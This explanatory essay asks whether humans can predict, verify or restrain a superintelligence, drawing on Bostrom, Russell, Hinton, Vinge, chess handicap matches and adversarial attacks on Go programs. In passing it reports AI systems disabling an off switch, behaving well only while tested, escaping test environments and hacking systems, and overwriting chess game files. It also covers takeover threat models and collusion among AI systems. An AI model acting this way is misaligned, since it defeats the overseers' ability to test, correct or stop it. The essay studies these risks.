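# Whether humans can predict or check a far more capable intelligence, and whether rival AI systems can restrain each other

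## What does it mean to predict, verify or restrain a more capable intelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether people could keep control of one. Pessimists often compare humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide. Others reply that people can often check work they could never have done themselves, or that several AI systems with different aims could restrain each other. Some of the disagreement arises because both sides use the word "control" loosely, without separating the abilities to foresee what a system will do, check what it has produced and stop it.

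### Superintelligence and the capability gap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning. In 2006 he defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in "practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creative work in science among those fields. The draft book chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) treats this definition as canonical. Bostrom leaves open what the intellect is made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, quotes another version, in which superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds", and notes that Bostrom admits it is vague.

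A superintelligence must be capable across a broad range of tasks, so a chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. The word also does not imply unlimited power. A superintelligence could not beat a competent child at noughts and crosses by legal moves, because careful play by both sides always ends in a draw.

One objection is that intelligence does not lie on a single scale. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different capacities, each well suited to the animal's way of life, and that it is unclear what calling one of them "more intelligent overall" would add. This objection counts against describing a machine as "a thousand times smarter than us". It is weaker against Bostrom's wording, which requires only that the system be better than humans in one field after another.

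The objection is also a good reason to define the capability gap, the difference in ability between an overseer and the system overseen, for a particular task, since the gap can be wide in one task and absent in another. Wiener (1960), a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, gave an early example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Checkers programs that learned from their own games could by then beat the people who had programmed them, but they still played the endgame clumsily. Wiener added that a machine may outdo people through speed and precision alone, without being more intelligent in any way.

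### Elo ratings

In games a capability gap has a number. Chess players use Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, in which a player's rating rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The ratings of two players then give the share of the points that each can expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

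The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Equally rated players each expect 50%. For a player rated 400 points below the opponent, the exponent is 1, so the expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. A deficit of 200 points gives about 24%, and 800 points gives about 1%. These are averages over many games. A player could score 9% over a hundred games with nine wins and no draws, or with eighteen draws and no wins.

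The rating formula requires contests with clear results. Most real work doesn't provide them, so applying the formula to AI supervision means first turning supervision into a game. The formula also places every player on a single scale, so it can't correctly describe three players if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

### Predicting, verifying and restraining

Predicting a system means saying in advance either what it will do or what the outcome will be. Verifying means establishing whether a particular answer, plan or claim is correct. Restraining a system means preventing or stopping its actions, whether or not anyone predicted them.

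A hip replacement patient who knows nothing about surgery can still predict the outcome with some confidence if she knows that her surgeon has done the operation hundreds of times and that nearly all of those patients were soon walking without pain. But she can't predict what the surgeon will be doing at any given minute, and once she is under anaesthetic she can't check the work or interrupt it.

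Suppose halfway through the operation, the surgeon finds a crack in the patient's thigh bone and repairs it with a technique nobody had mentioned to her. She did not predict this and could not stop it. She can still verify the result, because an X-ray and a few months of climbing stairs will show whether the repair has held. She could also have restrained the surgeon completely by refusing to sign the consent form on the morning of the operation, without predicting what the surgeon would do or judging whether the plan was sound.

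The patient is in a better position than the one that worries writers on AI. Her surgeon wants her to recover and would accept her refusal, and a hospital and a legal system back the consent form. But she checked the repair after the operation, when a bad result would have been hard to reverse.

Wiener's main concern was timing. He granted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but this might happen long after the machine had finished its task, when the means to stop it would be little use. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand, because they can no longer sense their body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can switch it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped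 production six months earlier. Restraint does not logically require prediction or verification, but a person who can do neither cannot tell when to use it.

### How Turing, Good and Minsky stated the worry

Alan Turing forecast a failure of restraint, in the sense used above, in about 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, he thought it probable that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should then expect the machines to take control. The engineer Eric Drexler quotes both remarks in his essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

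The mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could come to far exceed human intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The blog post *Good 1964* reprints the passage and Good's note that he gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and finished the text in May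 1964.

Under Good's proviso, the instructions for restraining the machine come from the machine, so people have to verify advice from the source they are worried about. Good did not pursue this difficulty there. He was modest about prediction. He believed that his theory of the brain would partly explain how the first ultraintelligent machine behaved, but machines would design all the later ones, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

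Good's dates were wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, records that Good guessed 1978 in 1962 and had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years, by 1970. These errors don't undermine his argument, which is about what follows once a machine designs better than people do. A limit on how far machines can improve would be a more serious problem for it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he did not prove it.

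The best-known quotations on this question are attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, but they are also the least reliably sourced. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes him as saying, "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." People would then survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and with luck might be kept as pets. Darrach also asked why nobody would simply unplug a computer that got out of hand. Minsky reportedly answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He reportedly added that it would disarm America and leave it at the mercy of the Russians, who were only about three years behind in AI. In this account, the machine does nothing to resist being switched off, but people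 depend on it too much to do so, partly because they have a rival.

According to Muehlhauser, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations that Darrach's article had attributed to him, and later called one of them, a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years, "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that many direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The lines about control may be accurate, but they are weak evidence.

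Minsky was more guarded in what he published under his own name four years earlier. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage in which he expected programs with a genuine capacity to improve themselves to start "a rapid evolutionary process". He left open "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines", and was sure only that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change what people do and hope for.

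### Where AI systems already exceed their supervisors

In some fields, AI systems have overtaken the people who supervise them. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for many years. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score that few people could match. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* adds that machines sometimes do better than people at predicting protein structures, but its main point is that AI abilities were uneven in 2025. No system came near human ability across all human tasks, many had surprising gaps, and systems that used language fluently did not necessarily have social skill or scientific creativity. AI therefore did not meet Bostrom's standard of "practically every field", but most supervisors already face a capability gap in chess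 and competition mathematics.

### Two routes to oversight

People who believe that oversight can survive a wide gap in capability usually propose one of two routes. In the first, humans do the checking themselves. Its supporters hope that judging an answer takes much less skill than producing it, as it did for the patient with her X-ray, and that people can widen this advantage by asking for work in a form that is easy to check. For example, a mathematical proof can be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It is much harder to say whether anything similar exists for a military plan or an economic policy.

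The other route is to have highly capable AI systems do the checking. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon can ask another surgeon, whose opinion is more useful if the two are not business partners. Similarly, one AI faction could check another. An AI faction is one AI system, or a group acting as one, whose aims differ from those of other AI systems of similar strength. In some proposals, rival systems only verify each other's work and report to people. More ambitious proposals rely on AI factions to restrain each other by force or threat. If the rivals only report, a person must still decide which to believe when they disagree, so this route does not entirely avoid the difficulties of human checking.

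Several machines do not necessarily make several factions. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves into a single machine. He welcomed this as "a possible route to world government", and he thought that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Drexler, replying to Turing and Minsky, instead wants many diverse systems that compete and check one another under conditions that make collusion difficult.

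## Does the fate of gorillas tell us what would happen to humans?

Two books made the comparison with gorillas well known. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, and attributes humanity's dominant position to its cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and Bostrom argues that humanity's fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way.

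Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the problem its name. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. The argument in both books runs roughly as follows:

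1. Humans control their environment and other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Gorillas therefore depend for their survival on what humans decide.
3. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than humans.
4. Greater intelligence would give a machine the kind of control that it gave humans.
5. Humanity's survival would therefore depend on what the superintelligence did.

This conclusion is about dependence, which is not always harmful. Mountain gorillas depend on humans as much as other gorillas do, yet their number has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, largely because rangers guard them, vets treat their injuries and tourists pay to see them.

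Predicting harm also requires the premise that the machine's goals would conflict with ours, which Russell argues for separately. He grants that a machine takeover is "logically possible", but says that if people had nothing else to go on, the only plausible response would be to ban human-level AI, which he thinks is unlikely to happen and hard to enforce. So he asks why better AI would be bad, and answers that people cannot state their purposes completely. A machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give tumours to every living person, because that would be the quickest way to run the trials. It would also have a reason to disable its off switch, since it could not finish the job if it were switched off. This reasoning doesn't depend on the gorilla comparison, which Russell uses only to support the claim that the less intelligent side loses a conflict.

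### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, states that claim as a general rule. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview with Lazarus (2023), he asked for cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. He dismissed Covid because the virus harms people but is "not in charge". The only real example he knew was a baby controlling its mother, who is wired so that she cannot bear its crying and who cares about its welfare. Hinton did not find this reassuring at the time, because a baby and its mother are much closer in intelligence than people and future machines would be.

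Two years later, Hinton based a proposal on this exception. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports a conference talk in Las Vegas in which Hinton said that any smart AI agent would soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He concluded that developers should build maternal instincts into such systems instead of trying to dominate them. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code and remove those instincts. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports Hinton's argument that it would not want to, just as a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows that the baby would suffer.

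The baby probably doesn't control anything. A baby who cries at three in the morning usually gets fed, but he can't stop his mother from having him vaccinated or moving the family abroad. He influences her because she already cares about him. So the example shows that a weaker party can do well without being able to restrain the stronger one, if the stronger one has the right goals. Russell would agree, but he worries that nobody knows how to give a machine those goals.

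Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of his own plan, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*. LeCun's system would act only to achieve set goals within fixed guardrails, which would include empathy, subservience to humans, and low-level rules such as not running people over. A column on TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine.

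Another objection is that real mothers are less reliable than the ones Hinton describes. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment to a newborn varies with her circumstances and with the help she can expect. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution had put enormous effort into shaping the maternal instinct, and developers have no comparable process to copy. He also said only that "most" caring machines would want to keep the instinct. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that he relies on the caring machines for protection from the others, and quotes him as calling the whole idea "the best I can do here, so far".

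### Gorillas did not design humans

People choose what AI systems will want, test early versions and contain them until they prove safe, whereas gorillas had no such control over how humans developed. Even the publisher's description of Bostrom's book includes this difference: "we get to make the first move". A 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times also contrasts the chance origin of the human lineage with the deliberate development of AI. In a fairer comparison, gorillas would have bred humans for thousands of years and kept only those that were kind to gorillas.

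Defenders reply that this advantage helps little if the designers can't tell what they have made. At the event Magdaleno describes, Hinton spoke of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. An AI system could likewise recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. He added that AI systems may start using more efficient languages that people cannot read, leaving little time to intervene while people still understand them.

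Some recent incidents support the analogy's defenders. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. This happened even though the models were well short of superintelligence and their developers had designed, trained and tested them. But people found out what had happened and could change the next system. Gorillas never had that opportunity, and this difference is the strongest objection to the analogy. How much the opportunity helps people depends on how well they can verify what a system will do before they give it power.

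### Culture and cooperation

Human dominance may owe less to individual intelligence than the argument assumes. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in inland Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare nardoo, a local fern, so that it was safe to live on, but the explorers ate it without the full preparation and grew weaker. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that no individual could have worked out in a few months.

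Experimental evidence supports the same view. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, and much better on problems that involved learning from others. The results suggest that young children differ from other apes mainly in their ability to absorb what other people know.

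Defenders of the gorilla argument can accept most of this. They answer that a modest advantage in intelligence made language and complex societies possible, and that the advantage then compounded as each generation built on the last. Apes raised in human homes have not picked up human culture, so a certain kind of brain is still necessary. Hinton also thinks machines would be better than people at accumulating knowledge. He told Lazarus that thousands of copies of a digital system could share what they learned, so that "when one agent learns something, all the others know it instantly". A language model also starts with much of what people have written down.

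The objection therefore makes it less plausible that one brilliant machine, cut off from tools and other minds, could quickly overpower a civilisation. But it does little to weaken the case that a large population of machines could do so if they learned from each other and worked alongside people for years.

### Intelligence and power

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. Seventy scientists signed it. President Truman probably never saw it, and the army dropped the bombs the following month. The signatories understood the weapon better than almost anyone, but they had no authority over its use.

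Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, build on this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that intelligence is a poor guide to it. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. People can use AI as another such tool. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policy should concentrate on keeping AI systems from acquiring power, rather than from becoming capable. Their view casts doubt on the fourth premise, that intelligence would give a machine control, because the machine would first need access to money, networks or machinery, which people would have to grant or fail to stop it from taking.

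Defenders reply that people are already granting this access. *Human Compatible* describes how airlines first used computers to plan flight schedules, then to assign crews and book seats, and later to reroute planes and rebook passengers when something went wrong. Each step saved money. In April 2018, the failure of one computer system delayed or cancelled about fifteen thousand flights in Europe. The book also points out that a machine does not need a gun to change what people do, because it may be in contact with them for hours every day and can gradually change what they expect and want.

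Intelligence alone did not give Szilard power, but he was one man competing with a government. An institution that found a machine's advice consistently better than its own judgment would have a strong incentive to hand over more decisions, and after some years it might no longer have staff who could make them. Even so, being more intelligent would not in itself give the machine access to those decisions, and people can refuse to grant it.

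### Bees, cats and rats

Many less intelligent species live with humans and do well. Beekeepers feed their colonies and treat them for disease. Cats have spread to every continent except Antarctica, mostly by living near people who like them or want them to kill mice. Rats do well even where people don't want them. City authorities have tried to exterminate them for centuries and have mostly failed, although people are better than rats at every kind of reasoning.

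These cases count against any simple rule that the less intelligent species suffers, but they offer limited comfort. Beekeepers take the honey, and in Britain and the United States, owners decide where their pet cats live and have most of them neutered. Animals can also stop being useful. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced most of them. Rats survive because they breed quickly and hide well, whereas humans breed about as slowly as gorillas. Even rats can be eliminated by a determined effort. Helicopters spread poisoned bait across the island of South Georgia, and in 2018 its managers declared it free of rodents.

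### Organisations

LeCun thinks that the less intelligent routinely control the more intelligent. In a post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, individually or collectively, and asked why leading smarter machines should feel threatening. If he is right, there are many more examples of such control than the one Hinton lists.

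Whole organisations are a better test, because they can do what no member could do alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its staff. The article, from a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, also reviews experiments that compared groups with individuals. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. On the hardest problems, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected them was usually not the one who had proposed them. In a 1952 study of a game like twenty questions, pairs and groups of four both beat individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs.

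Governments tax, inspect and occasionally dissolve organisations like these, sometimes after a long delay. The East India Company once had a private army larger than Britain's. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but did not end its rule in India until 1858, after a major rebellion.

Defenders of the gorilla argument have two replies. The first is that organisations are made of people, who need wages, have consciences and can report a crime. Most employees also want roughly what their neighbours want, which children governing a city of sociopaths could not count on. The second comes from AI Impacts itself, which warns that a fence can stop people from spreading but would do less to stop software, and that an AI may think very differently from a person.

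The other reply comes from a reader who comments below the article that companies are not superintelligent. A grandmaster who sees a modern chess program make a strange move assumes that the move is good, because he can't expect to find a better one. Nobody makes the same assumption about a company's strange decisions. Outsiders often spot a company's mistake years before it is corrected, and the share price may jump when the company finally dismisses its chief executive. Someone answering the comment accepts the point but says that companies may still be useful examples of people trying to constrain a powerful agent in advance.

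People can govern an organisation more capable than any one of them when it depends on their cooperation and they can see its mistakes. A superintelligence might not depend on human cooperation, and people might not be able to see its mistakes. LeCun's comparison with advisers has the same limit, because advisers are only a little smarter than the leaders they serve and live under the same laws.

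### Chess without a knight

In chess, we can measure how far extra resources make up for lower ability by having the stronger player start with pieces missing. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, played four games against the engine Komodo with small handicaps in his favour, such as an extra pawn. He drew three games and lost the last. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon had a much larger advantage, because Komodo played without one of its knights. He won their six-game match by five points to one.

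The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how many rating points the missing knight was worth. If Komodo was 900 points stronger than Smerdon, his expected score in an ordinary game was 1 / (1 + 10^(900/400)), or about 0.6%. He actually scored 83%, which is the expected score for a player about 280 points stronger than the opponent. The knight was therefore worth nearly 1,200 rating points. This figure is only a guide, because six games are a small sample and engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

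Smerdon could restrain Komodo without predicting its moves. A player who is a knight ahead can exchange pieces at every opportunity, because the extra knight matters more as the board empties.

How much a knight handicap matters also depends on how the engine plays. An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well. When it starts a knight down, it rates most lines as bad and does little to favor those in which a human is likely to blunder. Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project later built versions for handicap games, which avoid exchanges and aim for positions where people make mistakes. Grandmasters have lost fast games to the version that plays without a knight. Starting without a rook is a larger handicap, and strong grandmasters usually beat the version without a queen, although it still wins many quick games against club players. So a large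 enough advantage in resources can make up for a very large gap in ability, but the advantage has to be larger against an opponent designed to exploit human mistakes.

### The blind spot in Go

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found that a weak Go player could beat a superhuman one without a handicap. They began publishing this work in 2022 and described it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, a free program that plays better than any human. Their best attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

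Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick from the recorded games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play. These results don't fit the single scale used for Elo ratings, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the attacker.

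Repairs have only partly worked. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this added training, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

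These results are good evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit, but weaker evidence that people would find it in time. Wang's team could use KataGo's own network to predict its moves, and trained against copies that did not learn from their defeats. They could also lose any number of games while searching for a weakness.

### Opponents who ignore the rules

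Games are an incomplete comparison because a real adversary does not have to follow the rules. A chess engine can't put its missing queen back on the board, bribe the arbiter or pretend to be a beginner so that its opponent will agree to play for money. Other AI systems have already cheated at chess. Rogelberg mentions a March 2025 study in which AI bots overwrote the game's files or got another chess engine to choose their moves.

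People are not bound by the rules either, and can switch the computer off, call in more people or decline to play. They would also start with a much bigger advantage than an extra queen, since they own the power stations and run the armies. But while a stronger chess player cannot persuade the weaker one to hand over pieces, companies and governments may hand over their resources voluntarily, as the airlines did, because each transfer is profitable at the time. Handicap matches are therefore most informative about a machine whose access to resources stays fixed.

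### From possible to likely

The case of gorillas is enough to refute the idea that a species is safe simply because it came first. It shows that a species can come to depend on a more intelligent one and fare badly. Estimating how likely this is for humans would require a set of similar cases with known outcomes, and none exist because no species has ever designed its successor. The answer therefore depends on which comparison a writer picks, since horses and cats suggest different futures.

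Hinton's own estimates show how little the comparison settles. In 2023 he did not want to give Lazarus a number, then said that people who understand very little about two alternatives should say 50%. That method is fragile, because dividing the future into three outcomes instead of two would make each probability one in three. By 2025 he was putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, and he later told the audience in BetaKit's report that he "optimistically" thought it was below 15%, though he still believed that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. According to Egan, he said at a 2026 conference where the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to "doomerism" that nobody has a clue what AI will be like in ten years.

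A better estimate would require evidence about machines and the people who run them, especially whether safety tests can reveal a goal that a system has reason to hide, and whether companies would withdraw a profitable system that failed such a test.

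## If we cannot predict a smarter system's moves, what can we predict?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, believed that nobody could foresee what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He first encountered this problem in his fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with an amplified mind, but he never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first amplified human. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

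Vinge returned to the idea in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and gave it its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into this "opaque wall across the future". He distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which is a human mind running faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which would differ in kind. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

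Taken literally, Vinge's opaque wall rules out predicting either actions or outcomes, but he later defended a milder claim. In the email debate collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also ranked several possible futures by likelihood, though he joked that he had no business doing so. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge's claim now amounted to saying that big changes would come with superhumans.

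Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out in the same debate that even insects predict some human behaviour. A butterfly flees from large animals, which helps it escape people who try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have lived off humans for millennia without understanding anything about them. So a far weaker party can still predict some of a stronger party's actions. But insects evolved these rules as vast numbers with worse ones died, and people can't learn about a superintelligence that way.

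### The argument from Deep Blue

The usual argument for unpredictability is about chess. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, uses it for an argument with these steps:

1. Suppose that a person could predict Deep Blue's move in every position.
2. That person could sit down at a board, work out what Deep Blue would play, and play it.
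3. The person would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But the person plays worse than Deep Blue.
5. So the person cannot predict Deep Blue's move in every position.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extends the argument to all superintelligent systems and presents it as a proof. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" a system's specific actions, even when they know its final goals. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. Because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that no one could accurately predict its decisions.

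The proof shows less than the word "unpredictability" suggests. A person who predicts a thousand decisions and gets one wrong has not predicted "precisely and consistently", so the proof is compatible with very good forecasts. Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance. The later journal title, listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), claims only that "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent" is impossible.

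### How many moves a weaker player can predict

A player could predict nearly all of an engine's moves and still be much weaker than the engine. Suppose an amateur predicts 95% of the engine's moves, and a game lasts 40 moves. She will miss two moves in an average game, and will predict every move in only about 13% of games (0.95^40).

Now suppose she plays her predicted moves against an opponent as strong as the engine. Assume that half of her wrong predictions lose the game, the other half do no harm, and she draws whenever she avoids a losing mistake. Because she predicts 19 moves in 20 correctly, each move has a 2.5% chance of losing the game. Her chance of surviving all 40 moves is 0.975^40, or about 36%, so she loses nearly two games in three and her expected score is about 18%. Under the Elo formula, a player about 260 points weaker than the opponent would get that score.

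Data from real games support this. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compared tournament players' moves with the first choice of the engine Rybka 3. Players rated about 2700 chose the engine's move 56.3% of the time, and players rated about 1900 chose it 45.0% of the time. A player rated 800 points higher wins almost every game, but the stronger group matched the engine on only about eleven more moves in a hundred. The weaker players also made worse mistakes, with an average error more than twice as large.

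These figures measure agreement with an engine among people who were choosing their own moves, and the two groups faced different positions. Regan and Haworth estimated the engine's strength at only about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used. The data therefore show that large differences in results can come from a minority of moves, but not how well anyone predicts a superhuman player.

Some moves are much easier to predict than others. Kenneth Regan, who develops statistical tests for cheating at chess, explains in *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent* that a strong player is much more likely to find an engine's move when it is clearly better than the alternatives. If several moves are about equally good, a wrong prediction does little harm. Serious errors happen when only one move is good and its merits are hard to see.

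Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether grandmasters could find the moves of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its network for ideas that were missing from human games, then picked positions in which its move depended on those ideas. In one position, AlphaZero provokes a harmless-looking pawn move because this makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Four grandmasters, three rated above 2700, found AlphaZero's move in between 0% and 38% of the positions.

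The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's calculations and scored between 42% and 58% on new positions based on the same ideas. Each grandmaster saw only 12 or 16 positions per round, so the smallest of the four improvements was one more position solved. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help. Still, the results suggest that experts can learn to predict some of a stronger system's surprising actions, but that even the best players continue to miss about half of the hardest ones.

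Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. In chess, surprise depends at least as much on the position as on that difference.

### More time and better tools

Arbital's version of the argument applies only to people who predict "without machine aid". A reader commenting on the entry asks whether someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle someone could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

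Anyone with a copy of a chess program can avoid the delay by running it on a second computer to see what it will play in the current position. The team that beat the Go program KataGo used KataGo's network in much this way. A person with a copy could play as well as the program, but only by letting the copy choose the moves. The argument therefore limits only what an unaided person can predict.

Copies are less useful outside games. A chess position contains nearly everything the program needs to choose its move, whereas a system that runs a business reacts to emails, prices and people. A copy can predict the system's actions only if someone can give the copy the same information in advance. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently. And even if owners had a perfect list of the instructions their system was about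 to send to a factory, they might not be able to work out what the factory would produce.

### Vingean uncertainty

Someone who cannot predict a stronger player's moves can still predict the result of the game. Arbital calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty". As people become more confident that a chess program is strong, they become less able to predict its next move and more confident that it will win.

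In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. For that, he needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch his flight, drives competently and knows the city.

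A thought experiment makes the difference between predicting actions and predicting outcomes exact. Suppose that at every turn an amateur writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She has the same expectations about the next move from either program, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue. Against the random program she has a good chance of winning, because it will sooner or later play one of the terrible moves to which she gave a small probability.

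She would also interpret surprises differently, assuming that an unlikely move was probably good if Deep Blue made it but probably a blunder if the random program did. Her belief that Deep Blue is strong therefore affects her forecast of the result and how she interprets surprises, but it need not change the odds she gives to any single move.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay found this unremarkable, since someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room for months without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is fair. To be confident of an outcome, we need to know the system's goal and have evidence that it can achieve it, whether or not the system is intelligent. Deep Blue's programmers knew in 1996 that its goal was to win, but that was not enough to predict the result of that year's match against Kasparov, because its strength against him was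 in doubt. It lost by four points to two, according to a comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue*.

### Vinge's Principle and cognitive uncontainability

According to Vinge's Principle, an agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle does not apply to simple games such as noughts and crosses. It matters most for designers, because anyone who builds a system smarter than themselves, including an AI system that builds its own successor, must approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do. They have to rely on more abstract knowledge, such as how the system chooses between options.

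*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a wider problem, in which people can't hold all of a system's possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice still knows that the program won't knock the board over. A less capable system can also be uncontainable if it searches among options that people rarely consider, so a surprising action is weak evidence that a system is more intelligent than its supervisors.

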